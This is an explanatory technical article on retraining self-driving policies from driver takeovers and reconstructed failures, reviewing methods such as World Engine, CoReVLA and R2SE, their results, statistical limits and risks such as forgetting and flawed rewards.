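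Their own method looks for a better path in the six seconds before each takeover. Its candidates are the driver's correction moved 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, the 32 paths the policy had considered, and random variations of those paths. A separate network, the scorer, ranks them. It learns from normal driving which paths resemble good driving, and from the takeovers to score lower the paths that led to one. If the best candidate beats the recorded path by a set margin, as happened in about a third of cases, it becomes the new training target.

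With these targets, failures in the cut-in scenes fell to 18. Across all 587 valid scenes, the success rate rose from 70.87% to 81.60%, compared with 75.30% for direct imitation. Removing the margin and the six-second limit let the scorer replace far more of the recorded driving, but the policy did slightly worse.

Moving a correction earlier is a rough fix. If the driver braked at 4.5 m/s² because the gap was down to 4 metres, the car still brakes that hard on the shifted path, even though 1.8 m/s² would be enough when braking starts earlier. Some of the shifted paths also left the drivable area, so the scorer needs alternatives.

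Other takeovers need no correction. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), some of them from the ride-hailing company DiDi, analysed 2,843 takeovers from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. They wanted to discard casual takeovers and find when the trouble began in the others.

The program goes through the recording and predicts where each road user could be one second later, based on behaviour the policy encountered in training. If the road user's actual position had a predicted probability below 0.01%, the program classes the behaviour as unfamiliar. It marks the first such moment as the start of the problem. In a cut-in case, it ignored the parked cars and picked the moment the overtaking vehicle began to move across. If it finds nothing unfamiliar, it treats the takeover as casual.

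The researchers then trained the policy by reinforcement learning in simulated versions of the case, using fewer than five of the 100 cut-in cases. The collision rate was 6%, compared with 42% for a policy trained by replaying the logs. The simulations had to start before the takeover. When they started at the moment of takeover, the policy barely improved, because the mistake had already happened.

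This method would probably discard the van incident. If the policy had been trained on plenty of ordinary cut-ins and still reacted late, the van's behaviour would look familiar and the takeover would be classed as casual. Zhou and colleagues also exclude failures to detect an obstacle because they treat perception as separate from the driving policy, but an end-to-end policy includes perception, so it needs training on those failures too.

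An expert's correction can also fail. Zhong and colleagues let a policy drive in CARLA until it crashed, then calculated what would have happened if the car had followed a rule-based expert's plan just before the crash. Many of these plans still ended in a collision. The expert usually responds to danger by braking fully along its planned route, even when only swerving would help. Zhong and colleagues therefore added alternative plans that steered the car sideways, kept those that avoided the collision in a short simulation, and timed the takeover to begin while the collision was still avoidable.

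The human raters for WOD-E2E avoid the problem of late corrections because they judge paths from the moment the danger became visible. But this takes careful work that is hard to do for every flagged event in a large fleet.

### Turning the answer into practice

Once there is a better path, developers can train the policy to imitate it or to prefer it to the old one, or they can use the scene for reinforcement learning.

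*CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used preferences to train its driving policy. The policy is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and was adapted to driving. When it crashed or got stuck in a simulator, the researchers replayed the scene to a safety driver in a virtual-reality headset, who took over when the situation became dangerous. For each takeover, they recorded the images, the driver's actions, where the driver was looking and what the policy had done just before.

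The policy then learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no hand-written reward. For a scene x, the driver's action y⁺ is the preferred one and the policy's action y⁻ the rejected one. The policy gives each action a score g, and the probability of preferring the driver's action is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[g(x, y⁺) − g(x, y⁻)])).

The constant β controls how strongly a difference in scores affects the probability. With β = 1, equal scores give 50%, and scoring the driver's action 2 points higher gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights to raise this probability. Nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for a near miss, but the method treats the driver's action as correct. If the driver also braked late, the model is trained to prefer late braking.

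In one example, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a broken-down vehicle. The original policy kept its speed and hit it, while the retrained one changed lanes in time. On Dev10, a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%, or from two routes to five, and the driving score rose from 53.26 to 72.18. This improvement over the original policy is encouraging. Fang and colleagues also compare the 50% with 35% for the best earlier method, but that comparison means little because the 35% comes from the full set of 220 routes.

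Two related projects replaced the human with a program that has perfect information about the simulated traffic. In *TakeAD*, by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for Changan's technology arm, the program took over for two seconds when it expected a collision or its steering differed too much from the policy's. The policy learned from these takeovers first by imitation and then by a version of DPO. Over four rounds, its success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 25.35% to 40.83%, then levelled off. *TakeAD* attributes the plateau to the underlying policy, which couldn't properly recognise the state of traffic lights and so couldn't learn to respond to them from more takeovers.

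In *Learning from Mistakes*, a project with the carmaker Xiaomi, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trained on the second before each takeover. The program had not yet acted, so there was no better path to copy. Their policy, based on SimLingo, describes its decisions in words before it drives, so they gave it a warning to learn instead, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. In the last stage, they trained the policy in two-second reconstructions of the scenes, with a reward that penalised collisions and distance from the expert's path.

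The researchers added one component at a time. The last column gives the average time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the road users ahead if speeds stayed the same.

| Training added | Driving score | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.79 | 7.23 s |
| Expert's driving after takeover | 86.22 | 7.56 s |
| More urgent descriptions | 86.73 | 7.53 s |
| Warnings before takeover | 87.25 | 7.99 s |
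| Reinforcement learning | 87.79 | 8.16 s |

Copying the expert raised the driving score more than any other single step, and the early warnings did the most to increase the safety margin. Reinforcement learning added about half a point to the score, and two more rounds of the whole process brought it to 89.72.

Rejected paths can also be useful for training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, searched a large library of paths for ones that stayed within an average of one metre of the human's path but scored zero on a driving benchmark. They found at least one such path for 85.8% of their training examples and trained the policy to avoid them. On a difficult NAVSIM test, the policy scored 4.1% higher than the best comparable model. This method produces near misses without waiting for a fleet to have them,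 but the rules that label paths as failures can be biased.

All six projects that retrained a policy on takeovers, including *Improving While Deployed* and *Learning from Mistakes*, tested the retrained policy only in simulation, whereas World Engine's developers also ran road tests. Papers written with the help of Chinese companies document several parts of the loop in detail, but none follows a failure all the way to a released update.

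### Retraining, testing and release

The corrected van incident now joins the training data, where such examples are usually a small minority. Gao and colleagues got the best results when 20% of the examples came from takeovers and the rest from the original data. Training on takeovers alone gave the worst results, perhaps partly because the policy forgot ordinary driving. Ren and colleagues instead limited the changes by adjusting only the parts of the network that propose and select paths.

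The new version must then brake in time for the van. It should also brake for a faster van, a motorcycle and a van that leaves more room. But a policy can pass all of these tests by braking whenever a neighbouring car drifts within its lane, which would make the ride unpleasant and might cause a crash behind the car. Zhou and colleagues included such harmless movements in their tests. Even their best policy neither crashed nor passed in about 13% of the cut-in tests, which means it got stuck.

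Repeated testing can also inflate scores. If a company trains 20 equally good policies, each with a 90% chance of passing any given test case, the best score on 500 cases will typically be about 92.5% by chance alone. If the company releases the top-scoring policy and repeats the process with the same cases, it gradually selects policies that suit the test. The survey *Physical AI* recommends refreshing the test cases periodically and holding back a final set for reporting results.

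Waymo's Critic flags the original fault, helps train the Driver in the inner loop and verifies the fix. A blind spot in the Critic could therefore affect both the training and the test. Waymo's separate safety process may well catch such errors, but the December post doesn't explain what evidence that process requires.

After release, developers still have to check whether the fix worked. If the old version reacted dangerously late once per million miles, the new one would have to drive about three million miles without doing so to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. In their survey, Xu and colleagues recommend recording which data went into each version, so that developers can trace an improvement or a new fault to the examples that caused it.

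### The failures a loop never sees

A failure becomes training material only if it happened on the road, the car recorded it and someone or something recognised it as a failure. These conditions bias the sample. If hard braking triggers the recording, for example, the fleet collects late reactions when the gap to the vehicle ahead is small but misses equally late ones when it is large. The retrained policy may then learn to respond quickly to a van that pulls in 10 metres ahead but stay slow when the van is 16 metres ahead. On a faster road, where the difference in speed is greater, 16 metres may be too short a gap for that slow reaction.

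Simulation can supply some of the failures that have not yet happened on the road. Waymo says in its August post that its simulator lets it discover and test some of the rarest events, such as a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway, before its cars meet them. This helps with events the simulator can produce, provided the Critic recognises bad driving in them.

Failures that nobody recognises are harder to deal with. Outside complaints can reveal some, as when a Texas school district reported Waymo cars for passing stopped school buses. A company can also have people review a random sample of driving that its critic passed as normal. This works for common faults but is very slow for rare ones. If a policy reacts late once in 10,000 miles and the critic misses half of those cases, reviewers would have to watch about 20,000 miles of unflagged driving to find one, or nearly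 670 hours of video at 30 miles per hour. Developers could instead plant known failures in the logs and count how many the critic finds, but that would test it only on faults they already know about.

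## Does practising on reconstructed failures make a policy safer?

A driving policy can become safer in simulation by practising on rebuilt versions of the scenes in which it failed. In *World Engine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way, and the share of runs in which it crashed or left the road fell from 26% to 11% on 288 difficult scenes. The team, which included Huawei researchers, also tried the method on a development version of Huawei's driving system, where simulated collisions fell too. A later 200 km road test in Shanghai was much too short to show whether the car had become safer.

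### From a failure to a practice scene

The researchers first built World Engine around nuPlan, the public dataset of real drives. Their policy takes images from eight cameras and picks its path from a fixed list. It started by imitating human drivers in about 50,000 recorded scenes, half of the standard training set.

To find the policy's failures, Li and colleagues had it plan a path through each of those same scenes. A simple simulator moved the car along the path while other road users repeated their recorded movements, and the program marked the scene as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. The policy failed in 5,340 scenes, about one in ten, even though it had already trained on recordings of humans driving through them. The search selected scenes because this policy failed on them, not because they were uncommon, though the researchers call them "long-tail" or "rare".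 The test set, which they chose in a similar way, includes everyday situations such as traffic lights, stop signs and plain lane-following.

They then rebuilt each failure with 3D Gaussian splatting, using the recording from three seconds before the key moment to eight seconds after it. They rebuilt moving objects separately from the street, so the program can put a van somewhere it wasn't in the recording.

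A second learned model, the behaviour world model, produces new movements for the other road users. It starts from random paths for all of them and refines these step by step into plausible traffic. The researchers steer it by choosing where road users end up, which gives two kinds of variation. In one, everyone close to the car gets a new end point within a metre of the original, so the scene plays out slightly differently. In the other, the program picks one of the three nearest road users and gives it an end point within a metre or two of where the policy's car was heading. For example, a van that stayed in the next lane in the recording now cuts in. The program discards variations in which a collision is unavoidable from the start or a vehicle leaves the road. It stops after ten good variations or 30 failed attempts in a row.

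The policy drives through the rebuilt scenes, and the program keeps the frames in which the policy fails, nearly fails or deviates far from human driving. On nuPlan this produced 31,508 frames, about six for each original failure. Reinforcement learning on these frames and ordinary recordings, with a KL penalty for departing from the old policy, took 11 hours, compared with 179 hours for the original training.

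The reward is

no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time margin + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Every term lies between 0 and 1. The time margin is 1 if the car would hit nobody within the next second at current speeds. Causing a collision with a moving road user reduces the reward to zero, while a car that stands still safely and comfortably gets 7/12, or about 0.58. The tests score the policy with the same formula it practised on, except for small differences in how they measure progress and the time margin.

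### Seven ways to train

Li and colleagues compared seven versions of the policy. In the table, "rare" scenes are those that were hard for the original policy. The open-loop columns show scores for a single plan. The last three columns come from closed-loop runs. A run succeeds if the car finishes without causing a collision or leaving the road, and progress is measured against the human driver's path.

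| Further training | Open-loop score, common scenes | Open-loop score, rare scenes | Success, rare scenes | Progress, rare scenes | Driving score, rare scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.64 | 47.14 | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 |
| Imitation on rare recordings | 87.50 | 52.55 | 74.51% | 47.59 | 61.87 |
| Reinforcement learning on common recordings | 87.69 | 49.36 | 69.63% | 51.02 | 60.21 |
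| Reinforcement learning on rare recordings | 88.51 | 59.20 | 73.35% | 51.86 | 62.78 |
| Reinforcement learning on rare replays | 82.61 | 62.69 | 87.20% | 32.49 | 63.22 |
| Reinforcement learning on rare rollouts | 88.53 | 61.88 | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 |
| World Engine (rollouts with varied traffic) | 88.95 | 59.83 | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 |

The choice of training scenes affects the success rate. The two versions trained by reinforcement learning on recordings differ only in which recordings they used. Training on common scenes lowered the success rate by four percentage points, even though it raised the open-loop score on common scenes. Training on rare scenes avoided this loss but left the success rate about the same as before.

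Replacing imitation with a reward made little difference to driving success when the policy trained on fixed recordings. On the same rare recordings, the reward gave a better open-loop score than imitation (59.20 against 52.55), but the driving success rates differed by only about three scenes.

The large gains came from the rebuilt scenes. Training on replays, in which other road users repeat what they did in the recording, raised the success rate to 87.20%, only about five scenes short of World Engine. But the policy also made the least progress of the seven and got worse at common scenes. It seems to have learned to drive slowly, which the scoring encourages because it doesn't penalise a car for being hit from behind. The policy may have got worse at common scenes simply because it apparently trained only on rebuilt scenes, while the two rollout versions also used real recordings.

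In the rollouts, the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. A policy trained on them made the most progress but succeeded in only 77.96% of scenes. Adding the varied traffic raised success by 11 points but lowered progress by 9.

The World Engine policy probably drives more cautiously than the original policy. Its average progress is about the same, 47.66 against 46.71, but Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that this kind of score counts a failed run as zero progress. Dividing average progress by the success rate gives a rough figure for the successful runs alone, which is 63 for the original policy, 54 for World Engine and 37 for the version trained on replays. Some of the extra caution may be right, because the additional scenes World Engine survives are presumably ones where a driver ought to slow down.

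The final result is better supported than this account of what produced it. *WorldEngine*, the project's code page from the Hong Kong group OpenDriveLab, has a version of the same table marked "early stage". The World Engine row is identical, but every other row differs. Replays reach only 76.39% there, and rollouts without varied traffic reach 85.07%. Letting traffic react therefore adds nine points in that version and varying it adds four, whereas in the paper letting traffic react lowers the score by nine points and varying it adds 11. In both tables, World Engine comes first and training on common recordings does harm.

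### What a four-second test can show

A test run lasts four seconds, during which the policy plans eight times. At 50 km/h the car covers about 55 metres. The run counts as a success if the car is still on the road at the end and has caused no collision, even if it stopped for no reason or would have failed a moment later. The time margin in the driving score catches some of these cases, but the success rate does not. Four seconds is enough to test whether a policy brakes for a van, but it gives little evidence of whether the policy then gets past the van and back into its lane.

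The test uses the Intelligent Driver Model to move the other cars along their lanes, so it probably includes few of the deliberate cut-ins that the policy practised on.

The choice of scenes also affects the result. The researchers picked the 288 test scenes from 12,146 because their own planner had failed on them. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) criticises an older nuPlan test for selecting hard scenes in this way, because the selection reflects one planner's weaknesses. If two policies are equally good but fail in different scenes, the second will look better on a test built from the first one's failures.

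That can't explain most of World Engine's gain, because the three versions trained on recordings were also different policies from the original, and their success rates stayed between 70% and 75%. But the way the scenes were selected does limit how far the result applies to other policies. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, a planner called Qwen-Drive, trained only by imitation, scored 0.787 on the same 288 scenes, higher than World Engine's 0.701. The two tests used different traffic and slightly different scoring, so the scores don't establish which planner is better. They do suggest that some of these scenes are hard mainly for the planner used to select them.

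Chance is a smaller worry for the main comparison, where the gain is about 44 more successes out of 288. The scenes are not fully independent, because they come from only 89 drives (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Making the World React Realistically*), but a gap that large is still unlikely to be luck. Some gaps in the table are only three or five scenes, and those could easily be luck.

### Ten or fourteen times the data

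After practising on its failures, the policy trained on 50,000 scenes did better than one trained by imitation on all 103,288. This is probably the most useful result here for a developer, because World Engine needed no new recordings.

The bigger claim is that practice had the same effect as about 10 times as much data. The paper's text and the OpenDriveLab (2026) data release both give that figure, while Li and colleagues give 14 times on their project page. Starting from 50,000 scenes, that would be 500,000 or 700,000. No one trained on that many, so both figures come from extending a curve far beyond its last point.

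Small changes in the slope of the curve greatly change the estimate of how much extra data would match World Engine's gain of 15 points. If each doubling of the data adds four percentage points to the success rate, the gain is equivalent to 3.8 doublings, or 14 times the data. At five points per doubling it is equivalent to about eight times the data, and at three points about 34 times. The researchers also describe the curve for rare scenes as flattening, in which case even unlimited ordinary recording might not match the gain.

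The multiplier is specific to this policy and this test. The policy has only 58.3 million weights, and a bigger network might learn more from the same recordings, as in NVIDIA's scaling study. Practice would then offer a smaller advantage.

### Huawei's simulated tests

Li and colleagues repeated the procedure at a much larger scale on Huawei's driving system. They started with a policy trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving, then trained it further on a mix of one million clips from World Engine and five million clips of common driving.

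The tests ran on the cars' onboard computer, using simulated sensor data. Each run lasted about 20 seconds, five times as long as the nuPlan runs.

| Test scenarios | Number of cases | Type of event | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions at intersections | −24.1% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Collisions with a vehicle cutting in | −45.5% |
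| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Dangerously short time to collision | −13.4% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving objects | −13.2% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with fixed objects | −20.0% |

Every measure improved, including those for common driving, where a policy trained on emergencies might have got worse. The starting point was already strong, which probably made further gains harder.

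The reliability of each figure is hard to judge because the text gives the reductions as percentages, without the number of collisions. A fall of 45.5% could mean a drop from 11 collisions to six, or from 110 to 60. If two equally good policies had 17 collisions between them, the new one would have six or fewer by chance about one time in six. If they had 170, it would have 60 or fewer less than one time in 10,000.

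The cause of the improvement is also less clear than on nuPlan, where a version trained further on common recordings served as a control. The Huawei comparison sets the original policy against one that had a further 15,000 processor-hours of training, most of it on clips of common driving. Some of the improvement, especially in common driving, may have come from the extra training and not from the rebuilt failures. Nobody outside the project can check this, because the test platform and driving data belong to Huawei.

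### 200 kilometres in Shanghai

For the road test, the researchers installed the policy in an AITO M9, a production car, running in development mode. The car drove a 65 km route of motorways and elevated roads twice by day and a 70 km route of town and residential streets once at night. The new policy completed all 200 km without a disengagement, while the old one needed one safety-critical intervention.

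That intervention happened when a car in the next lane began to merge in front. The old policy did not respond and even tried to accelerate, so the other driver had to abandon the lane change. In a similar situation, the new policy adjusted its speed early and passed without either car having to swerve. Li and colleagues conclude that the improvement carries over from simulation to the road.

The incident is informative about how the old policy fails. As a comparison of safety, though, the test is very weak. To see how weak, suppose that interventions happen independently at an average rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of none in d kilometres is

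P(0) = e^(−λd).

The largest rate that is still compatible with a clean drive, at 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean drive would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λd) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / d ≈ 3 / d.

By the rule of three, if no events occur in d kilometres, the true rate could still be as high as three per d kilometres. After 200 km without an intervention, the true rate could therefore be as high as one every 67 km.

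The old policy's intervention rate is almost as uncertain. It had one intervention in 200 km, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one every 36 km to one every 7,900 km. The two policies' ranges overlap almost entirely.

One can also ask how often two equally good policies would produce the same result. Let both have the rate λ and drive the same distance d. The probability that the old policy has one intervention and the new one has none is

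λd e^(−λd) × e^(−λd).

The probability that the intervention happens under the new policy instead is the same product. So if there is exactly one intervention in total, there is a 50% chance that it happens under the old policy and makes the new one look better.

If the new policy has no interventions, the old one must have at least five for the result to be unlikely by this standard, because (1/2)⁵ is about 3%. If the old policy needs one intervention every 200 km on average, it would have to drive about 1,000 km to collect five, and the new policy would have to drive the same distance without any. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as the 13% to 45% reductions in the simulated tests, would take far more driving.

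The two policies didn't meet the same traffic either. In a simulator, the same van can cut in front of both, but on the road, a busier afternoon could account for the difference in results. The Shanghai test shows that the new policy can drive a real car on these routes, which a simulator can't show, but it adds almost no evidence that the new policy is safer than the old one.

### Failures that never become practice

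Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The method finds only failures that the recordings contain, so it misses situations that no car in the fleet has recorded, such as an unusual road layout or a new kind of behaviour. Varying the traffic can rearrange what was recorded, for example by making a van cut in, but it can't add something new, such as a burning van.

As in RAD, the rebuilt images get worse away from the recorded path, and the policy may learn from the flaws. The behaviour world model is also least convincing for pedestrians, cyclists and disorderly traffic. This could be why collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell less in Huawei's tests, although other explanations are possible.

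World Engine has one advantage over simulators that generate video. In the nuPlan system, the simulator uses the positions and sizes of vehicles to calculate whether they have collided, so a van can't vanish before the impact. But its traffic comes from a model of recorded driving, so the simulated drivers may have the same bias towards safe endings described in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*.

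Hu and colleagues, from Tongji University and other institutions, also point out that a simulated vehicle in World Engine keeps the lights it had in the recording. Its brake lights therefore don't come on when it brakes for the policy's car, and it can't signal before a lane change that the recording didn't contain. When they added working lights to a simulator of their own, the lights affected how the policy's car drove in a quarter of the scenes. They also object that when World Engine needs to show a side of a recorded vehicle that the cameras never saw, it replaces the whole vehicle with a generated version, which makes the parts that were accurate worse. They did not retrain a driving policy in their improved simulator, so how much these flaws affect what a policy learns remains unknown.

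The hand-written reward is a further limit, and the researchers accept that it misses some of what people want from a driver. Zhu and colleagues found a serious omission in the nuPlan-style score that World Engine's reward closely follows. They made 42 pairs of paths that were alike except that one of each pair ran against the traffic, for 8.8 metres on average. The scores were practically identical, because the formula doesn't measure direction and counts an oncoming lane as road. The reward therefore doesn't penalise the policy for entering an empty oncoming lane, and only the KL penalty and the ordinary recordings discourage it from doing so.

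World Engine has also had only one successful round, and repeating the cycle tended to destabilise the nuPlan policy. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (July 2026), a survey, describes the area as early-stage and notes that most methods still use their feedback as a fixed dataset for a single stage of training.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The nuPlan experiment is unusually easy for outsiders to repeat because the code is public and OpenDriveLab released the data in April 2026, including the rebuilt scenes and the variations with altered traffic. But no independent group appears to have published results from retraining the policy.

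The closest supporting result is from *SimScale*, by some of the same researchers. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of planner on real and simulated scenes together. Scores rose by up to 8.6 points on a hard benchmark and 2.9 on the standard one, and they kept rising as the researchers added simulated scenes but no new recordings. Zhang and colleagues also achieved their gains from rejected paths without harming routine driving. Neither paper tests World Engine, but both make it more plausible that concentrating on failures works.

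The most useful outside work so far is less reassuring. Zhu and colleagues, at the University of North Texas and Toyota InfoTech Labs, took planners that other groups had already improved with reinforcement learning and ran them on World Engine's 288 scenes. They changed only how the simulator carried out each plan. In one setting, a controller steered a simulated car towards the planned path, which smooths out abrupt movements in the plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly at each planned position.

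| Planner | Effect of reinforcement learning with a controller | Effect with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger version | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |

For three of the four planners, reinforcement learning helped in one setting and hurt in the other. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller but rose from 26 to 111 with playback. Most of its plans included slowing down. But half a second later, the next plan would set a higher speed for the same moment, by about 2 metres per second on average, so the slowdown kept being delayed and the car ran off the road.

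These planners were not trained in World Engine, and NoRD shows that a gain can survive the change, so World Engine's own result may well survive it too, but this needs checking. Li and colleagues describe the simulator as using a controller, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that the released test program uses playback. If one group tested with a controller and another with playback, they could run the same policy on the same scenes and disagree about whether practice had made it safer.

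## Can repeated retraining make a policy worse?

Repeated retraining can make a driving policy worse, even when every round uses real failures. In *World Engine*, one round of training worked well, but further rounds tended to destabilise the policy. Other methods have kept policies improving for five or more rounds in simulation, but a fleet would go through far more over years of updates.

### How a network forgets

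Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. It happens because the same weights help produce the response to a van cutting in and the response to an open motorway, so training that changes one response can change the other.

A toy policy with a single weight, w, shows the problem. It brakes when w × v is greater than 1, where v is the speed, in metres per second, at which a vehicle in the next lane moves sideways towards the self-driving car. A van starting to cut in moves at 0.5 m/s, and a car wandering harmlessly within its lane moves at 0.2 m/s. With w = 1.5, w × v is 0.75 for the van and 0.3 for the wandering car, so the policy brakes for neither and may hit the van.

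Any w between 2 and 5 would make the policy brake for the van and ignore the wandering car. But if engineers retrain the policy only on cut-ins and reward early braking, nothing in the training data stops w from rising to 6. The results are then 3 for the van and 1.2 for the wandering car, and the policy brakes needlessly on open motorways whenever a neighbouring car drifts a little.

In a real network with millions of weights, the effect depends on two gradients. Let g₁ be the gradient of the error on the new examples and g₀ the gradient of the error on the old ones. A small training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg₁, which changes the error on the old examples by about

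−η (g₀ · g₁).

If both sets of examples would change the weights in similar ways, the dot product is positive and training on cut-ins also improves motorway driving. If they would change the weights in opposite ways, the dot product is negative and motorway driving gets worse. Training on cut-ins alone never computes g₀, so nothing in the training run shows that motorway driving is getting worse.

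An average test score can hide forgetting. Suppose an update fixes 300 of 10,000 test scenes and breaks 200 others. The success rate rises by one percentage point, but the car now fails in 200 scenes it used to handle. Some researchers therefore also report a forget rate, the share of test cases that score lower than before the update. In this example, it would be at least 2%.

### World Engine's later rounds

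After a successful round, the natural next step is to find the improved policy's remaining failures and train on those. When the World Engine researchers tried this with their nuPlan policy, several rounds tended to destabilise it. They think the network, with 58.3 million weights, was probably too small to absorb new corrections without disturbing what it had already learned. They give no scores for the later rounds, so it is unclear whether the policy lost ordinary driving skills, earlier corrections or both.

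The method already mixed ordinary recordings into the training data and penalized departures from the original policy with a KL term, both to protect against forgetting. The paper leaves open whether larger models or better limits on policy change would keep training stable over several rounds. A larger network might help if limited capacity is the cause, but it would not correct a faulty reward or misleading training data.

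The Huawei experiment doesn't settle this, because it also reports only one round. It does suggest that later rounds would have fewer failures to practise on. Huawei's policy had trained on far more driving, and a much smaller share of its scenes counted as failures, though practising on them still helped.

### A faulty score, round after round

A flaw in the reward can do more damage over several rounds of retraining than in one. The nuPlan-style score that Zhu and colleagues tested does not account for the direction of traffic. Suppose a policy trained on such a score enters an empty oncoming lane in 1% of overtakes and gains some progress each time. If that rate doubles every round, the policy will enter the oncoming lane in 32% of overtakes after five rounds.

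A KL penalty may not prevent this drift if each round measures change from the previous round's policy. Going from 1% to 32% in one step gives a divergence of 0.85, while the divergences of the five doublings add up to only 0.14, and the largest is 0.08. Measuring every round against the original policy would limit the drift more strongly, but also limit useful corrections as they build up.

A critic that consistently misses some kinds of mistake causes a similar problem, especially if it both finds the failures and checks the fixes, as Waymo's does. Suppose a policy makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and the critic detects 80 of them. Each round of training halves the detected mistakes but doesn't reduce the others. After five rounds, 2.5 detected and 20 undetected mistakes remain per million miles. The critic would measure a 97% fall in mistakes, but the true fall is 77.5%.

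In this example, the policy has not even exploited the critic. If the critic misses a mistake that saves time, reinforcement learning will make that mistake more common. The measured rate can then keep falling while the true rate rises.

### Data shaped by earlier versions

In a self-improvement loop, each version of the policy affects the situations that the next version trains on, whereas a fixed set of human recordings stays the same whatever the policy does. If an update makes the car leave longer gaps, for instance, the fleet will record fewer vans pulling in close ahead. The policy's response to close cut-ins could then get worse with little evidence of it in the fleet's data. Overcaution can also sustain itself, because a car that always waits at a busy junction never records a successful merge.

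The policy's own errors also make it harder to find good training targets. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning from Mistakes*, a separate project from the Xiaomi study with the same main title. In one comparison, they let a policy drive, then trained it on the positions it had reached, using the human's recorded drive as a guide to the correct path. If the policy has drifted several metres to one side, the human's path may no longer be a sensible one to follow. On a set of difficult nuPlan scenes, the policy's score rose from 60.67 to 67.34 out of 100 in two rounds, then fell to 63.58 by the fifth.

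### Mixing old data with new

The simplest protection is to keep training on old examples alongside the new ones. *World Engine* describes its training data as the mixture

p = (1 − α) × recorded driving + α × simulated driving,

where α is the share that comes from simulation. In the toy policy, motorway examples would produce errors as soon as w rose above 5, and training would push it back down.

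Retraining with too few old examples makes the policy forget what it learned earlier, but too many leave the rare corrections with little influence on training. Xiaomi's study got its best results with 20% takeover data, and Huawei used one generated clip for every five clips of common driving. Neither figure establishes the right mix for a tenth round, when the training data must also include corrections from the nine earlier rounds.

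A developer can instead retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data collected so far. This keeps later rounds from overwriting what the network learned in earlier ones, but it takes much longer. For World Engine's nuPlan policy, the original training took about 16 times as long as the practice round. Retraining from scratch also doesn't fix a faulty reward, and rare skills still count for little in the average.

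### Separate specialists for hard cases

R2SE, a method released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, leaves the original policy's weights alone and puts the corrections in separate adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights. If a network layer uses a table of weights W, the adapted layer uses

W + AB,

where A and B are two much narrower tables. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 weights. With R2SE's setting, in which A and B are 16 wide, one adapter adds 8,192. Training changes only A and B, so removing the adapter restores the original policy exactly.

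R2SE first runs the original policy, or generalist, over its training scenes and selects the hardest 1%. It then trains six adapters on these scenes by reinforcement learning, while mixing in ordinary scenes and keeping part of the original imitation objective. During driving, the six adapted versions of the policy, or specialists, each propose a plan. R2SE measures how much the plans disagree, compares this with the disagreement on the hard training cases, and uses the result to decide whether the specialists or the generalist should drive.

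The main test used 12,146 NAVSIM scenes. The reward in training followed the same formula as the test score.

| Version | Overall score | Progress | Avoiding at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 87.0 | 81.8 | 98.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without imitation | 87.9 | 80.9 | 99.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with imitation | 89.7 | 84.3 | 98.7 |
| The same, with a choice between generalist and specialists | 91.6 | 86.8 | 99.0 |

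Without imitation, the policy avoided more collisions but made less progress, which suggests it had become too cautious. Keeping the imitation objective restored the progress, and letting the policy fall back on the generalist added almost two more points to the overall score.

R2SE also reduced forgetting by 41% compared with reinforcement learning applied to the whole planner. The researchers tried another common remedy, elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills. It limited general forgetting well but left the largest share of hard cases unsolved, so protecting old skills can prevent a policy from learning new ones.

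Some driving got worse even though the generalist was protected. On Bench2Drive, where the policy controls the car, the overall success rate rose from 67.26% to 69.54%, or about five more routes out of 220. Success at emergency braking rose from 83.33% to 90%, but success at merging fell from 58.75% to 53.33%. Keeping the generalist unchanged doesn't help in scenes where R2SE wrongly chooses the specialists.

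The researchers also imitated a stream of new data by splitting the training set into five random parts and adding them one at a time. The score improved at every stage. But random parts of one dataset resemble each other, whereas a fleet may encounter snow in one round and a new country in the next.

### A memory of corrections

Gong and colleagues' own method, R2LPL (June 2026), stores corrections and trains on them again in later rounds. Their planner receives the positions of nearby road users instead of camera images, and chooses among 4,096 possible four-second paths. Each round has five steps:

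1. Let the current policy drive in simulation. Mark the four seconds before each collision or departure from the road, moments with less than one second to collision, and clear disagreements with the human driver, such as falling more than 3 metres behind.
2. Score possible paths from each marked moment for safety, progress, comfort and keeping to the road and route. If the car is still close to the human's recorded position and speed, similarity to the human's driving makes up 80% of the final score. Further away, it makes up 5% or nothing.
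3. Discard any moment from which no acceptable path exists.
4. Train on the new corrections, the stored ones and some ordinary recordings.
5. Update the memory, which holds up to 4,096 corrections spread across different types of scene and mistake.

The training error is

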